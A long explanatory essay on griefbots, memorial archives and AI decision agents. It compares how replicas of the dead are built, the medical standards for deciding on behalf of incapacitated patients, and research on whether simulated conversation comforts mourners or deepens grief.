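# Griefbots and AI Decision Agents: Simulating the Dead for Comfort, Representing Their Choices, and the Case for Keeping the Two Apart

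## What griefbots, memorial archives and decision agents are

A griefbot is an AI system that simulates a dead person in conversation. The user types or speaks, and the system replies in something like the dead person's manner, sometimes in a copy of their voice. Griefbots are also called deadbots, deathbots, ghostbots and postmortem avatars. A memorial archive stores what a person wrote or recorded and plays it back on request, without generating any new words. A decision agent predicts, states or carries out what a particular person would choose, usually because that person can no longer say.

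Griefbots concern the dead, while most work on decision agents concerns people who are alive but incapacitated, such as those unconscious after a stroke or with advanced dementia. People discuss the two together because both can use the same messages and recordings, and some designers would like a single system to do both. Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" for an agent that produces new content in a dead person's character and may also take actions.

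Working griefbots have existed for about ten years. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. The first version only looked up whichever of his sentences best fitted the question, but Kuyda's team later made it write new ones in his style (Scientific American, *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?*, 2025). Around the same time the journalist James Vlahos recorded his dying father and built a "Dadbot", the forerunner of the company HereAfter AI. Griefbots drew wider attention in 2021, when a newspaper reported that Joshua Barbeau had used the website Project December to chat with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death (Spitale and Germani, *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, 2025). Mourners no longer need a specialist product. In *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China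 who had talked with a simulated dead person for at least a month, and 17 of them had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

### One archive, two questions

Suppose a woman of seventy-four has sent 40,000 messages over the years, and one summer she let her son record six hours of her talking about her life. Then she has a stroke. While she is unconscious, a doctor asks the son whether she would want to be resuscitated. She dies a few weeks later, in October. The following spring, the son opens the archive and types, "Were you proud of me?"

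At a dozen words per message, the archive comes to nearly half a million words, about as long as five novels. Most of it will be about train times and shopping, and she wrote all of it to particular people for particular reasons. She was hardly ever trying to leave evidence of her wishes about resuscitation or to settle her son's doubts.

### How a replica is built

Griefbots are usually built from social media posts, emails, text messages, photos, videos and voice recordings, according to Spitale and Germani. Some families deliberately create material while the person is alive. Vlahos held about twelve one-hour interviews with his father, which produced roughly 200 pages of transcript, as Shi and DiFranzo report in *Beloved Afterlives* (2026).

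Nothing is made up at this stage, but the collection is already slanted because the person collecting leaves things out. One of Li and Lan's interviewees gave the chatbot her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but held back anything she considered a family shame. The son in the example may likewise hold back the messages his mother sent during her divorce, in which case the replica will represent a woman who never divorced.

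Next, the system needs a way to turn a question into a reply, and designs differ greatly in how they do this. The oldest method is a script. Vlahos's Dadbot matched the user's text against patterns and followed branches he had written, leading to stories, jokes, songs and clips of his father's voice. It failed obviously when no pattern fitted.

Retrieval replaces the hand-written branches with search. A typical version converts every recorded passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question the same way and returns the closest match. HereAfter AI's *How does HereAfter work?* describes the result for relatives, who ask the app a question aloud and hear a memory in the person's actual voice. Fortune (2024) describes a similar approach at StoryFile, a California company whose software picks the most relevant answer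 from videos the person recorded.

Every word in a retrieved reply is the person's own, but the system chooses which clip to play for each question, and it can choose wrongly. If a mother once said "I was so proud I could have burst" about her daughter's wedding, the system may well play that clip when her son asks whether she was proud of him. Companies also record replies that don't answer a specific question. Tikvah (2026) retells the case of Peter Listro, who learned at eighty-three that he had blood cancer. A StoryFile producer directed him to say "I love you too" and "bye for now" to the camera, for conversations that his family would have with the recordings after his death.

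New words appear only with generation. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, having learned the odds from an enormous body of other people's writing. The cheapest way to point such a model at one person is prompting: the builder leaves the model as it is and puts a description of the person, perhaps with sample messages, in front of the conversation. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, did this for a study with 16 bereaved people. They gave the model GPT-4 each participant's account of the dead person's personality and way of talking, and that was enough for a chat of about twenty minutes. (A researcher relayed the replies by hand and edited them lightly.)

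A replica built from a short description fills the gaps with generic prose. For the Scientific American article, the writer supplied about a dozen of a dead father's emails and letters and a 100-word sketch of him. The replica produced the phrase "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which the writer recognised as the voice of news stories and nothing like that of a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. A replica can also overuse its description. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, tried the service You, Only Virtual on their own data. They described the person as funny, kind, driven and devoted to the family, and the replica kept repeating the description back.

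With 40,000 messages, a builder would more likely combine search with generation. The system would find the twenty messages closest to the question and put them in the prompt, and the model would use them to write a reply. Some of the reply will be based on those messages, but the user cannot tell which parts unless the product shows its sources.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder trains it further on the person's own messages, so that her spellings, jokes and habitual worries become more probable in everything it writes. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, define postmortem avatars by this step. The Taiwanese columnist 張 (2026), in *逝者往生者的Ai數位分身一個正在2026膨脹的市場與它尚未定價的風險*, puts the cost of personalising a small model at under $50 in 2026, down from about $500 in 2023. Fine-tuning tends to capture style better than fact. A model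 that has learned how the mother wrote will write the same way about things she never mentioned, and a closer imitation makes these inventions harder to notice.

The builder of a generative replica also has to choose whether it speaks in the first or third person. In first-person mode, the replica speaks as the dead person ("I love tulips"), which researchers call reincarnation. In third-person mode, the system speaks about the dead person ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"), which they call representation. Manning and colleagues switched between the modes by changing the instructions in the prompt. Third-person mode can still produce invented claims. One of their examples of it is "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you", which no record could support.

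A builder may then add a voice clone, a synthetic voice made from recordings that can say things the person never said. The start-up Eternos used 300 recorded phrases from Michael Bommer, a man with terminal cancer, so six hours of the mother should be more than enough. The clone takes her timbre, accent and pace from the tapes, but its sentences come from another source, and the software has to estimate the feeling she would have put into them. Moving faces made from photographs have the same limits, and in China they cost as little as ¥20 (about $3), according to Spitale and Germani. The words and the likeness can also come from different people. In 2025, an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey, a man shot dead in a road-rage incident, addressed an Arizona court with a script written by his sister.

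Users continue to shape the replica after they start talking to it. Li and Lan's interviewees corrected replies that felt wrong ("Dad, you never used to talk to me this way"), so the replica gradually came to reflect more of the mourner's own idea of the person. Later, memories users had made with the chatbot began to blur into real ones.

An outsider often cannot tell how a product produces its replies. Shi and DiFranzo read the public pages of 93 systems, including pet memorials and general tools for copying a persona. They found that 45 used only scripts or recordings and four grounded their output in sources. The public pages for the other 44 were vague about how the replies related to the record, or did not mention it.

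### The three products at work

When the son asks a memorial archive his question, it returns the closest match among the things she said. This might be a passage from the fourth hour of tape, where she describes watching him graduate. If there is no match, the archive returns nothing, and a well-made one displays a notice that it found nothing. The archive searches for an answer to the doctor's question in the same way. It might return a message she sent to a friend in 2019, after visiting her brother on a ventilator: "Don't ever let them do that to me." The message is real evidence, but somebody still has to interpret it. She may have meant the ventilator, the months he spent on it, or only that the afternoon had been dreadful.

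When the son asks whether his mother was proud of him, a griefbot answers, "Of course I was. I should have said it more." She might have said exactly that, but a language model would produce something similar for almost any mother, because that is how mothers in its training text reply to sons who ask. If the reply would have been the same whether or not she was proud, the son learns nothing about her from it, even if it does him good. The griefbot would answer the doctor's question just as fluently in her voice, with no better basis for the answer.

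A decision agent is designed to represent a person's choices rather than imitate their character. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called ACPAgent on the language model GPT-4o. Fifteen volunteers aged 40 and over, all able to speak for themselves, told it their preferences. They then compared its decisions with their own on whether they should receive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in five scenarios. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes systems that instead use statistics to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics, beliefs or past behaviour would prefer.

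The mother never trained an agent, so one would have to work from her messages, data on patients like her, or both. It might usefully report that she would probably decline, cite three messages that support this and one that points the other way, and note that nothing since 2021 bears on the question. A decision agent has no role in answering the son's question, which involves no choice to predict.

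Real uses do not always fit these categories. 張 retells a Wall Street Journal story about Brian Dema, who loaded about 17,500 pages of his late father's notes, manuscripts and business papers into Anthropic's model Claude. Dema regularly asks the resulting "RichieBot" for business advice. It is a griefbot in form, but its output informs decisions, which Dema makes about his own affairs and not on his father's behalf.

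### What would count as a good answer

The son's question once had a true answer, but nobody can check it now. A reply might be good because it is accurate or because it helps him, and it may do only one of these. He is the best judge of whether it helped. The participants in Manning and colleagues' study cared more about whether a reply felt right emotionally than whether its facts were correct. That seems reasonable in a private conversation, but less so if he then tells his sister what their mother "said".

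The doctor's question has a stricter standard. A good answer matches what the mother would have chosen in her actual medical situation, even if it is the answer her son least wants to hear. Sim and colleagues' scenarios range from a treatable infection, through incurable cancer with a year or two to live, to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. Someone can sensibly want CPR during the infection and refuse it in the last weeks, so a bare "yes" or "no" from an agent is not much use.

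Researchers can also test how accurate such answers are in general by asking people what they would want while they can still speak, then comparing their replies with the predictions. Each answer should include an accurate level of confidence, because a mistake could end or prolong the patient's life against her wishes. If the record holds nothing relevant, the agent's best output is "unknown", and the doctor then falls back on existing medical methods for making the decision.

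### How medicine decides for people who cannot

An advance directive, or living will, is the obvious place to look for a person's treatment wishes. *PreCare* (2025), a study of AI assistants for people planning their care, describes it as a document in which a person records the life-sustaining treatment she would choose or names somebody to decide for her. Advance care planning is the wider process of considering, discussing and recording such wishes.

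A surrogate, or proxy, decides for an incapacitated patient. The surrogate is usually a relative, and in the example it is the son. In some countries the mother could have appointed him in advance through a lasting power of attorney, which takes effect only when she loses capacity, the ability to make the decision herself. In Singapore, where Sim and colleagues work, neither an advance care plan nor an appointed proxy binds the doctor on resuscitation. Some other jurisdictions enforce the patient's written wishes by statute.

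A surrogate's first task is substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made. When nobody knows what she would have wanted, the surrogate applies the best-interest standard and chooses what would serve her welfare. A decision agent, as defined here, attempts only substituted judgment, so it is no longer doing its job if it selects what would be good for her instead of predicting what she would choose. Human surrogates also confuse the two. The son has to separate what she would want from what he wants for her, at a bedside and probably without sleep. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that proxies misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

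### Decisions before death and after it

Questions about resuscitation, tube feeding or a move to a nursing home no longer arise once the patient dies, and the surrogate's authority over her treatment generally ends too. Others then have to decide whether to bury or cremate her, how to divide her estate, what to do with her accounts, and whether anyone may use her face or voice. A will and an executor deal with much of this. An agent could in principle predict whether she would have wanted hymns at her funeral, but a valid will takes precedence over any prediction about who should inherit her house.

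What should happen to a dead person's accounts is the least settled part. Inverse advises people to include digital assets in their wills, with instructions on who may have access, what to delete, whether to create a digital version of themselves, and when that version should "die". *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) tested requests that survivors might make on ChatGPT and on Replika, a companion chatbot. The requests were to delete a dead friend's history as the friend had wished, pass an account on to children, reveal the friend's age and credit card number, and pretend to be the friend to make the user feel better. The last request amounts to asking for a griefbot, although nobody has built one for the purpose or given permission for it.

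Legal protection for dead people's likenesses and data is patchy. Shi and DiFranzo note that a California law, AB 1836, covers digital replicas of dead people in certain expressive uses. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does not protect dead people's data.

### What psychologists mean by grief

By the spring the doctor's question is long past and the son is grieving. Much of the argument over griefbots depends on what healthy grieving looks like, and Hatherley and colleagues set out the main ideas.

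Continuing bonds is the view that an ongoing inner relationship with the dead can be part of healthy grief. Some bonds centre on objects, such as photographs, clothing, a gravestone or a social media page. Others are experiences, such as sensing the person's presence, hearing their voice as an inner monologue or imagining a conversation with them. A memorial archive is similar to the photographs. A griefbot is closer to the imagined conversation, with the large difference that the replies come from outside the mourner's mind.

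In the dual-process model of the psychologists Stroebe and Schut, grieving people alternate between two kinds of activity. Loss-oriented activity is yearning, ruminating and working through feelings. Restoration-oriented activity is learning to do what the dead person used to do, forming new relationships and revising one's plans. People who get stuck in either kind run a higher risk of lasting trouble. In this model, the son's evening with a replica is loss-oriented, and whether it is a problem depends largely on how he spends the rest of his week.

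Prolonged grief disorder is grief that causes serious distress or impairment and exceeds what would be expected given the person's culture, religion and social setting. It must last at least six months under the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) or twelve under the American psychiatric manual (DSM-5). The son, whose mother died in October, could meet the ICD-11 threshold in April but not the DSM-5 threshold until the following October.

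### The market

There seems to be no separate figure for the griefbot market. According to 張, the research firm Research and Markets values the "digital immortality" market at $35.8 billion in 2026 and expects it to reach $60.99 billion by 2030, growing 14.2% a year. That category includes AI avatars, copies of living people's personalities and cloud storage of memories. Michigan Public (2025) reported a forecast that the digital afterlife industry would quadruple to nearly $80 billion over a decade, which implies a starting value of a little under $20 billion. That forecast also covers the management of dead people's digital assets. The totals differ mostly because they define the market differently.

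Shi and DiFranzo, who searched mainly in English, found 24 static memorial sites and 29 services offering some form of AI or interactive afterlife for humans. Prices range from a few dollars for a text session to thousands for a custom video avatar.

The companies are fragile. HereAfter AI charged $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or $199.99 once, and told customers they could download their recordings if it ever had to shut down. *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (小金牙, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that news of the company's closure came in July 2026 and that account holders had to email it to get their recordings back. They can keep the recordings but lose the question-and-answer system that made them feel like a conversation. StoryFile filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024 but is still operating. Eternos, now renamed Uare.ai, announced $10.3 million in funding in November 2025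 and mainly markets to living professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double.

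## The case for griefbots as comfort and remembrance

Bereaved people already talk to the dead without software. They say good night to a photograph, argue with a father while driving, or keep a voicemail for years because his voice is on it. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, build the philosophical case for griefbots on habits like these. They argue that mourners have always used whatever technology was available, from tombs and shrines to Facebook pages, and that a chatbot is one more such tool. Nineteenth-century families dressed and posed a corpse for a last photograph, and in 1920 Thomas Edison described plans for an apparatus to reach the dead, as Scientific American recalls.

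A practice isn't good just because it is old, since swindlers in the same period sold fake photographs of ghosts. Krueger and Osler's stronger argument concerns what a mourner loses. People who are close develop what the two philosophers call habits of intimacy, such as talking through the day, steadying each other's feelings and spending time together. Telling a partner about a colleague's unkind remark changes how you feel about it, because she may share your outrage or suggest a kinder reading that you had missed. When she dies, you also lose the help she would have given you in coping with grief.

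A griefbot can take up a little of this because it replies in a familiar manner and is always available. Krueger and Osler cite earlier research in which some mourners felt more in touch with a dead person through a Facebook page, which they could open at any time, than through visits to the grave. If the son in the example used to ring his mother after a bad day at work, a replica can ask what his manager did this time, which a photograph can't do. The replica has to sound enough like her for him to settle into talking, but for this purpose it doesn't have to tell him anything true about her.

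Krueger and Osler don't recommend this for everyone. They assume the dead person consented and concede that a company paid by usage has a reason to prolong grief.

### The worry about replacement

The objection they take most seriously comes from two other philosophers, Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben. Buben distinguishes recollection, which keeps us aware of what we have lost, from replacement, which lets us carry on as though we had lost nothing. Both philosophers count photographs as recollection and chatbots as replacement. Stokes adds that a mourner who chats with a replica uses the dead person as a means of feeling better, and implies that she loved whoever filled a certain role, which something else can now fill. He compares a memorial profile to a stuffed pet, and an avatar to a new pet of the same breed given the old one's name.

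Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, but doubt that chatbots do it. A griefbot offers only what they call thin reciprocity. The son can tell it about his day, but it has no experiences of its own to share, and he always knows this. They argue that this limitation helps him, because it keeps him aware of his loss and pushes him towards a different kind of relationship with his mother.

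That reply works for the griefbots of 2022. But Stokes was worried about later ones, and design can hide the fact that a griefbot has no life between conversations. One that remembered last week's conversation and sent the first message of the morning would seem to have such a life. The reply would then depend on whether users remember that it doesn't.

Campbell, Liu and Nyholm argue in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* that a relationship with such a bot cannot truly continue the old one. Supporters can accept this because, in their view, the son's continuing bond is with his mother, and he uses the bot to maintain it, much as he might use her letters.

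### Playing along

Fictionalism is the view that some talk makes better sense as useful make-believe than as literal claims. Krueger and Osler apply it to Eugenia Kuyda, who built the Roman Mazurenko bot. They think she imagined for a while that she was talking to her friend, without ever being fooled, and that this did her good. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Mallory extends the idea to chatbots in general. He considers their output literally meaningless but meaningful within the fiction.

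The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story give the fullest version of this case in *Chatbots of the dead*. They compare a griefbot to an improvising actor who has studied a character sketch, and the user to an audience member who joins in the play. They also describe the chatbot as a prop that responds, using the philosopher Kendall Walton's term for an object that prompts people to imagine something and helps to settle what they imagine. A letter can also be a prop. When Kurzweil reads one that her grandmother wrote to her grandfather in 1967, with news of a ten-cent raise, she pictures his face as he reads it.

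If a griefbot is an actor, it doesn't need to be complete or even especially realistic. Nobody expects one actor's Napoleon to be the only faithful one. Kurzweil and Story imagine a family that builds two bots of the same grandfather, one for his jokes and one for his wartime experiences. They also imagine a bot for a newly bereaved partner that sometimes breaks character to ask how well the portrayal fits her memories. Kurzweil told Scientific American that a griefbot is less like a painting than "a bucket of paint". She and Story want mourners to do much of the building themselves, because choosing what to include means thinking hard about the person, and they distrust companies that sell a finished replica.

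Hatherley and colleagues distinguish two claims. Descriptive fictionalism is the psychological claim that users do play along, and evidence could refute it. Prescriptive fictionalism is the claim that users should play along, and it could be true even if none of them do.

Krueger and Osler mostly make the descriptive claim. Kurzweil and Story make both, and the two are in some tension. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. When his secretary asked for time alone with it, he concluded that she thought it had a mind. Kurzweil and Story find this patronising and suggest that she was playing along with the program's pretend therapy session. Yet they also warn readers against using griefbots as stand-ins for the dead, which would be pointless if nobody made that mistake. They cite the journalist Cody Delistraty as someone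 who did. He tried to re-create a loved one as faithfully as he could and felt "broken" when the illusion burst.

The advice also has to be possible to follow. Telling a widow to treat the voice on her phone as a performance does little to protect her if she can't do so when she is alone at night.

### Joshua Barbeau's account

Supporters and critics of griefbots both cite the user Joshua Barbeau, whose fiancée, Jessica Pereira, died of a rare liver disease in 2012, aged 23. Project December, which the video game designer Jason Rohrer made in 2020, let people write their own characters and talk to them through OpenAI's GPT models. Barbeau used Jessica's old messages to create a character based on her.

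Nieman Storyboard's reprint of the newspaper story, with the reporter's notes, includes the end of their first conversation. Barbeau said he was surprised that ghosts still needed sleep. The replica replied that they did, "Maybe a little less." They chatted for another hour until he passed out again. The next afternoon he thanked it, said the conversation had fulfilled something in him, promised to return and told it he loved it. It answered that he deserved happiness and added, "I will be here waiting for you."

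The joke about ghosts fits fictionalism well, since Barbeau had cast the replica as a ghost and was enjoying playing along. The promise is harder to interpret, because the transcript would look the same whether he made it in earnest or as part of a game. He explained, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," but "your emotions are not an intellectual thing." So he did not believe the replica was Jessica, and his explanation suggests that his feelings did not depend on believing it. Henrickson (2023), in *Chatting with the dead*, uses the same case to show that such chats have real effects on the living, whatever the status of the other party.

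Strong feeling doesn't by itself show that the make-believe has failed, since people also weep at films they know are fiction. Barbeau's later behaviour is mildly reassuring too, because that first conversation with the replica was by far his longest. Rebecca Nolan, who built a "Dadbot" of her late father, is a better counterexample. While she was making it, she learned that her mother was dying. As Hatherley and colleagues retell it, she was wary of the project, yet part of her thought that if it worked she might not have to lose her mother as well. That thought was about the real world, not part of the make-believe. One label they offer for it is "alief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word for an automatic, emotional response that persists despite what a person believes.

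So the descriptive claim is probably right about what most users would say if asked, but too strong as an account of everything that goes on in their minds. The published cases are also a poor sample, because they come from people willing to talk to a journalist.

### First person against third person

Manning and colleagues tested the two modes with the 16 bereaved people mentioned earlier, whom they recruited through social media and personal contacts. The participants were 22 to 50 years old, and ten had chosen a grandparent. Nine had lost the person at least five years before, and only two had lost them less than a year before.

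Each Zoom session lasted about an hour. One researcher, the facilitator, stayed on camera throughout. A second, the operator, introduced themselves, turned the camera off and relayed messages between the chat and GPT-4. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, so a conversation of about 20 minutes allowed perhaps a dozen exchanges. Participants tried both modes, in varied order, and then compared them in an interview. In third-person mode, the system introduced itself as a narrator, something like a family archivist.

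Participants generally preferred first-person mode, although the researchers give no count. One man said it felt like "actually talking with my grandpa". A woman whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death thanked the replica for keeping the promise. Another woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". (The paper is oddly inconsistent about whom she had lost: it lists a grandmother, and elsewhere mentions her mother and her sister.)

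Some people preferred the third-person mode instead. One liked it because it "felt less like impersonating" and found the first-person replica "almost too real". Another thought the narrator was more like her grandmother than the impersonation was, because both the narrator and her grandmother talked *at* people rather than with them.

Emotional fit outweighed facts, most clearly when a replica failed. One man's replica of his stepfather had the background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used. "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore," the man said, and he couldn't re-engage. A woman accepted "mija", her grandmother's word for her, but winced at the other Spanish endearments. The successes also depended on emotional fit. One participant was moved by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come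 from, though it would suit almost anyone who has looked after a relative.

The researchers had expected the choice between a first-person replica and a third-person narrator to matter more than it did. Several participants began calling the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone else. One typed, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path," and the narrator answered with what his grandfather would have said. Nobody treated a first-person replica as a narrator.

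This is encouraging for the descriptive claim. One participant stated fictionalism neatly: "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" The same finding is awkward for anyone who hopes that design will keep the fiction visible. A narrator who says "your grandfather was" plainly reminds users that the grandfather isn't there, but people ignored the reminder as they typed. The reminder also had a drawback, since the man who enjoyed talking with his grandpa was uncomfortable when a stranger appeared and claimed to represent the grandfather. Kurzweil and Story's bot that breaks character might draw similar complaints.

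The study provides only limited evidence of comfort. Manning and colleagues used text only, so their findings don't cover cloned voices. Each participant had volunteered to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost, and did so in a single session with a sympathetic researcher present. Nobody measured their grief before or afterwards. The woman who described "closure" felt it within the hour, and the feeling may have faded within days. Participants worried that they might become dependent with longer use. They also asked the replicas about things they themselves had never known, so a warm and fitting answer could easily have been an invented memory.

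### Mourners who had already tried it

Earlier evidence comes from people who had turned to chatbots on their own. In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners for about 65 minutes each and read their chat logs where they could. Scientific American described this as a study of digital ghosts and reported that the mourners rated them more highly than even close friends, but the paper's own findings are more mixed.

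Only five of the ten had simulated the person they lost, as Undark (2024) also noted. The others used Replika, the companion app, as a friend or romantic partner. The most dramatic testimony, "I believe she saved my life", comes from a widower whose Replika played his girlfriend, so it isn't evidence for griefbots. A woman who simulated her father two months after his death said that talking to friends and family "was more effective". She used the replica late at night, and to avoid wearing her family out with the same subject.

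The five who did simulate the dead had different reasons for doing so. One had written his own chatbot from conversations with his father. He still opens it on special days for his daughter, who never met her grandfather, and steps in when it can't answer her. Another, whose father had been distant, wanted to hear what his father might have said in a conversation they never had. The replica offered to pray for him. He described the prayer as one that any pastor would say, and found it touching. A third said he used the bot "to refresh my memory, so that I could connect with the memory", which is very close to what Krueger and Osler had in mind.

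Xygkou and colleagues found that most users valued their human relationships and treated the chatbot as an addition to them, rather than withdrawing from other people as the researchers had feared. Being able to talk without fear of judgement seemed to make being around others easier. Users simulating a dead person were also forgiving, and when a replica contradicted itself, some blamed the dead person's own imperfections. The man who gave up on his simulated stepfather over a greeting was less tolerant, perhaps because these users had sought the experience out and had more invested in it.

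The findings are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Nine of the ten people interviewed were men, and eight lived in the United States. The researchers recruited through social media and chatbot forums, with help from the makers of Replika and Project December, so people who had tried a griefbot and hated it were unlikely to take part. Xygkou and colleagues met nobody who had failed to connect with a chatbot, and they suspect their recruiting was the reason. The study had no comparison group and relied on participants' own accounts of their grief. The interviews do show that some mourners used a simulation of a dead person, knew what it was, and were glad of it.

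### What a memorial archive offers

Griefbots have an advantage over archives when people have unresolved questions for the dead, because they can produce new words. An archive can't contain a conversation that a distant father never had. The Scientific American writer used Project December to ask a simulated father why he had always been so selfish. The replica mentioned his hard early life and said, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The writer came away with more sympathy for the real man, whether or not he would ever have said that.

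An archive is better than a generative bot for learning about the person who died. In Krueger and Osler's paper, a friend of Mazurenko's asked the Roman bot for advice and felt that he was getting to know Mazurenko more deeply than before. Mazurenko's mother said she was learning what her son had thought about subjects they had never discussed. Their pleasure makes sense if the bot's words were Mazurenko's. In the first version they were, because it only looked up his messages. A generative version could make up advice and opinions in his style, and his mother would then be learning views he may never have held.

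A griefbot that only retrieves a dead person's own words can still feel like conversation. Fredric Kurzweil, a conductor, fled Vienna in 1938 and afterwards kept nearly all his papers. After he died in 1970, his son Ray stored them for about fifty years. Ray and Fredric's granddaughter Amy then turned them into "Fredbot", which answers questions only with sentences Fredric wrote. Ray found it "like talking to him". Amy, who was born after Fredric died, could ask it questions and know that each sentence in its answers was his, even if he had written it in answer to something else.

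Real records also contain details that nobody would think to ask for. A model imitating Amy's grandmother would produce plenty of affectionate remarks, but it would be unlikely to mention the ten-cent raise. Relatives can also check a record together. If the son and his sister disagree about what their mother thought of his career, they can play the same tape and argue about what she meant. If they each talked to a griefbot privately, they would have two sets of remarks and no way to choose between them.

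Kurzweil and Story are enthusiastic about chatbots, but they say that chatbots neither shrink nor replace the archives behind them. Their suggestions include a bot that discusses the person and her papers as a museum curator would, and one that links its replies to scans of the original documents. A family that keeps the originals can build either of these later, or a first-person replica, but no family can work out what she said from a replica's conversations alone.

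## The case that lifelike replicas and voices can deepen grief

Critics of griefbots argue that some mourners who use a lifelike replica will grieve more severely, or for longer, than they would have with only photographs and recordings, even if talking to it comforts them in the moment. They expect the risk to grow as the replica gets closer to the real person, especially in voice.

People also cry at funerals and in therapy, so tears during a session don't show whether a replica deepens grief. The average user's experience doesn't show this either, because prolonged grief disorder affects a minority of bereaved people. *Desire thinking as a cognitive mechanism of yearning after bereavement* (Comtesse and Smith, 2026) puts the rate at about one in twenty. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 9.8% after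 natural deaths and 49% after unnatural or traumatic ones. A replica could therefore be harmless to most people who lose an elderly parent but dangerous for parents whose child was murdered.

A replica might harm mourners by renewing their yearning, helping them avoid the fact of the death, making them dependent, or disappearing when the company that runs it fails. It might also spoil their memories, which would be a harm even if the replica made them feel better. No published study seems to have followed griefbot users and a comparison group for a year, so the evidence on these harms is indirect.

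### Renewed yearning

Yearning, an intense desire for the dead person, is the central symptom of prolonged grief disorder. The psychologists Comtesse and Smith explain it with a theory from addiction research. In this theory, a craving begins with an unbidden thought and grows when the person deliberately elaborates on it, for instance by imagining a drink in detail. This elaboration is called desire thinking. Comtesse and Smith adapted a questionnaire about it for mourners, with items such as "I imagine myself being with [name] now."

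They gave it to 275 adults in the first six months after a death, and followed them up six and twelve months later. People who did more of this imagining at the start yearned more six months later, even after allowing for their initial yearning. Someone one standard deviation higher on imagining scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on yearning (a standardised coefficient of 0.19). Yearning in turn predicted later attempts to feel close to the dead person, such as keeping up a routine as a way of caring for them (0.22). The indirect link from imagining, through yearning, to this behaviour a year later was weak (0.04).

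A griefbot does some of this imagining for the user. If the replica asks about the son's day in his mother's voice, he no longer has to imagine having her on the phone. If elaboration increases yearning, a machine that elaborates on demand might increase it further. This is an inference, because Comtesse and Smith didn't study griefbots. They measured yearning with a single question, and they concede that another factor, such as general distress, could drive both the imagining and the yearning. They also suspect that picturing a reunion is the gentler part of desire thinking, and perhaps a comforting one. Symptoms were more closely related to the other part, in which people repeat to themselves that they want the person back and find it hard to stop. It isn't clear which part a nightly chat with a griefbot more closely resembles.

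Severe grief may also lead people to use griefbots. In *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*, Eisma, de Lang and colleagues (2025) let 72 bereaved adults look freely at a set of images, and those with worse symptoms were more drawn to pictures of the person they had lost. If a future survey finds that the heaviest griefbot users are grieving the most, the griefbots may not be the cause.

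White and Fessler (2017), in *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief*, offer a more specific reason to think that realism matters. When a partner goes missing, overlooking their return is usually worse than responding to a false alarm, so the mind keeps searching, even after a death. This is why widows hear footsteps on the stairs. Realistic images didn't exist when this system evolved, and White and Fessler think it may partly treat them as signs that the person is alive, even when the mourner knows they are dead.

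A survey of 164 people who had lost a dog or cat in the previous two years or so asked how often they briefly mistook some sight or sound for the pet. The strongest predictor was how often they looked at photographs of it, ahead of attachment and time since the death. In a second survey, of 142 owners, those who had seen a badly damaged body reported fewer of these mistakes, while seeing an intact one made no difference.

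By this reasoning, a voice that answers questions should be a much stronger false sign of life than a photograph. But the evidence is correlational and comes from pet owners, and such mistakes are common and often harmless. White and Fessler cite a study of elderly widows in which 30% heard their husbands a month after the death and 6% did by the last of three surveys. Some mourners find the experience reassuring.

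Under the same theory, a griefbot might also ease yearning instead of provoking it, for as long as it stayed switched on. White and Fessler suggest that calls and video chats now keep many military families from feeling a deployment as anything like grief, and a griefbot might work the same way. If lifelike images prolong the search, photographs do too, as White and Fessler accept. They want more research on mementos and memorial pages, and point out that some clinicians advise mourners to contemplate photographs. Critics who think family albums are harmless need to show that a replica is different in kind, or say how much realism is too much.

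### The voice by itself

A designer can add a voice to a replica without changing what it writes, so the voice's effect is a separate question. Pizzoli, Vergani and colleagues (2024), in *The Sound of Grief*, looked for research on listening to the voices of the dead, found none, and turned to posts on Reddit. Some people there described replaying old voicemails as too painful, while others found it comforting.

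Pizzoli and colleagues treat synthetic speech separately from these recordings because someone other than the dead person chooses the words. They argue that a made-to-order conversation could strengthen the wish to deny the loss, particularly in people with insecure attachments. They also worry that listeners may not realize the speech is synthetic. Someone wearing a virtual-reality headset can easily tell that the scene is digital, but a voice message arrives on the phone in the same way whether a person or a program made it. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper has no data of its own.

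A little evidence from real recordings suggests that one child can welcome a dead parent's voice while a sibling finds it unbearable. *The usage of family audiobooks as a legacy for grieving children* examined audiobooks that dying parents recorded for their families. One relative reported that two of three children listened occasionally, depending on their mood, while the eldest "doesn't want to listen to anything at all". Another child refused to continue with one chapter but later listened to individual chapters more often. One boy played the audiobook when his friends came round. These are adults' descriptions of how children felt, but they agree with the Reddit posts.

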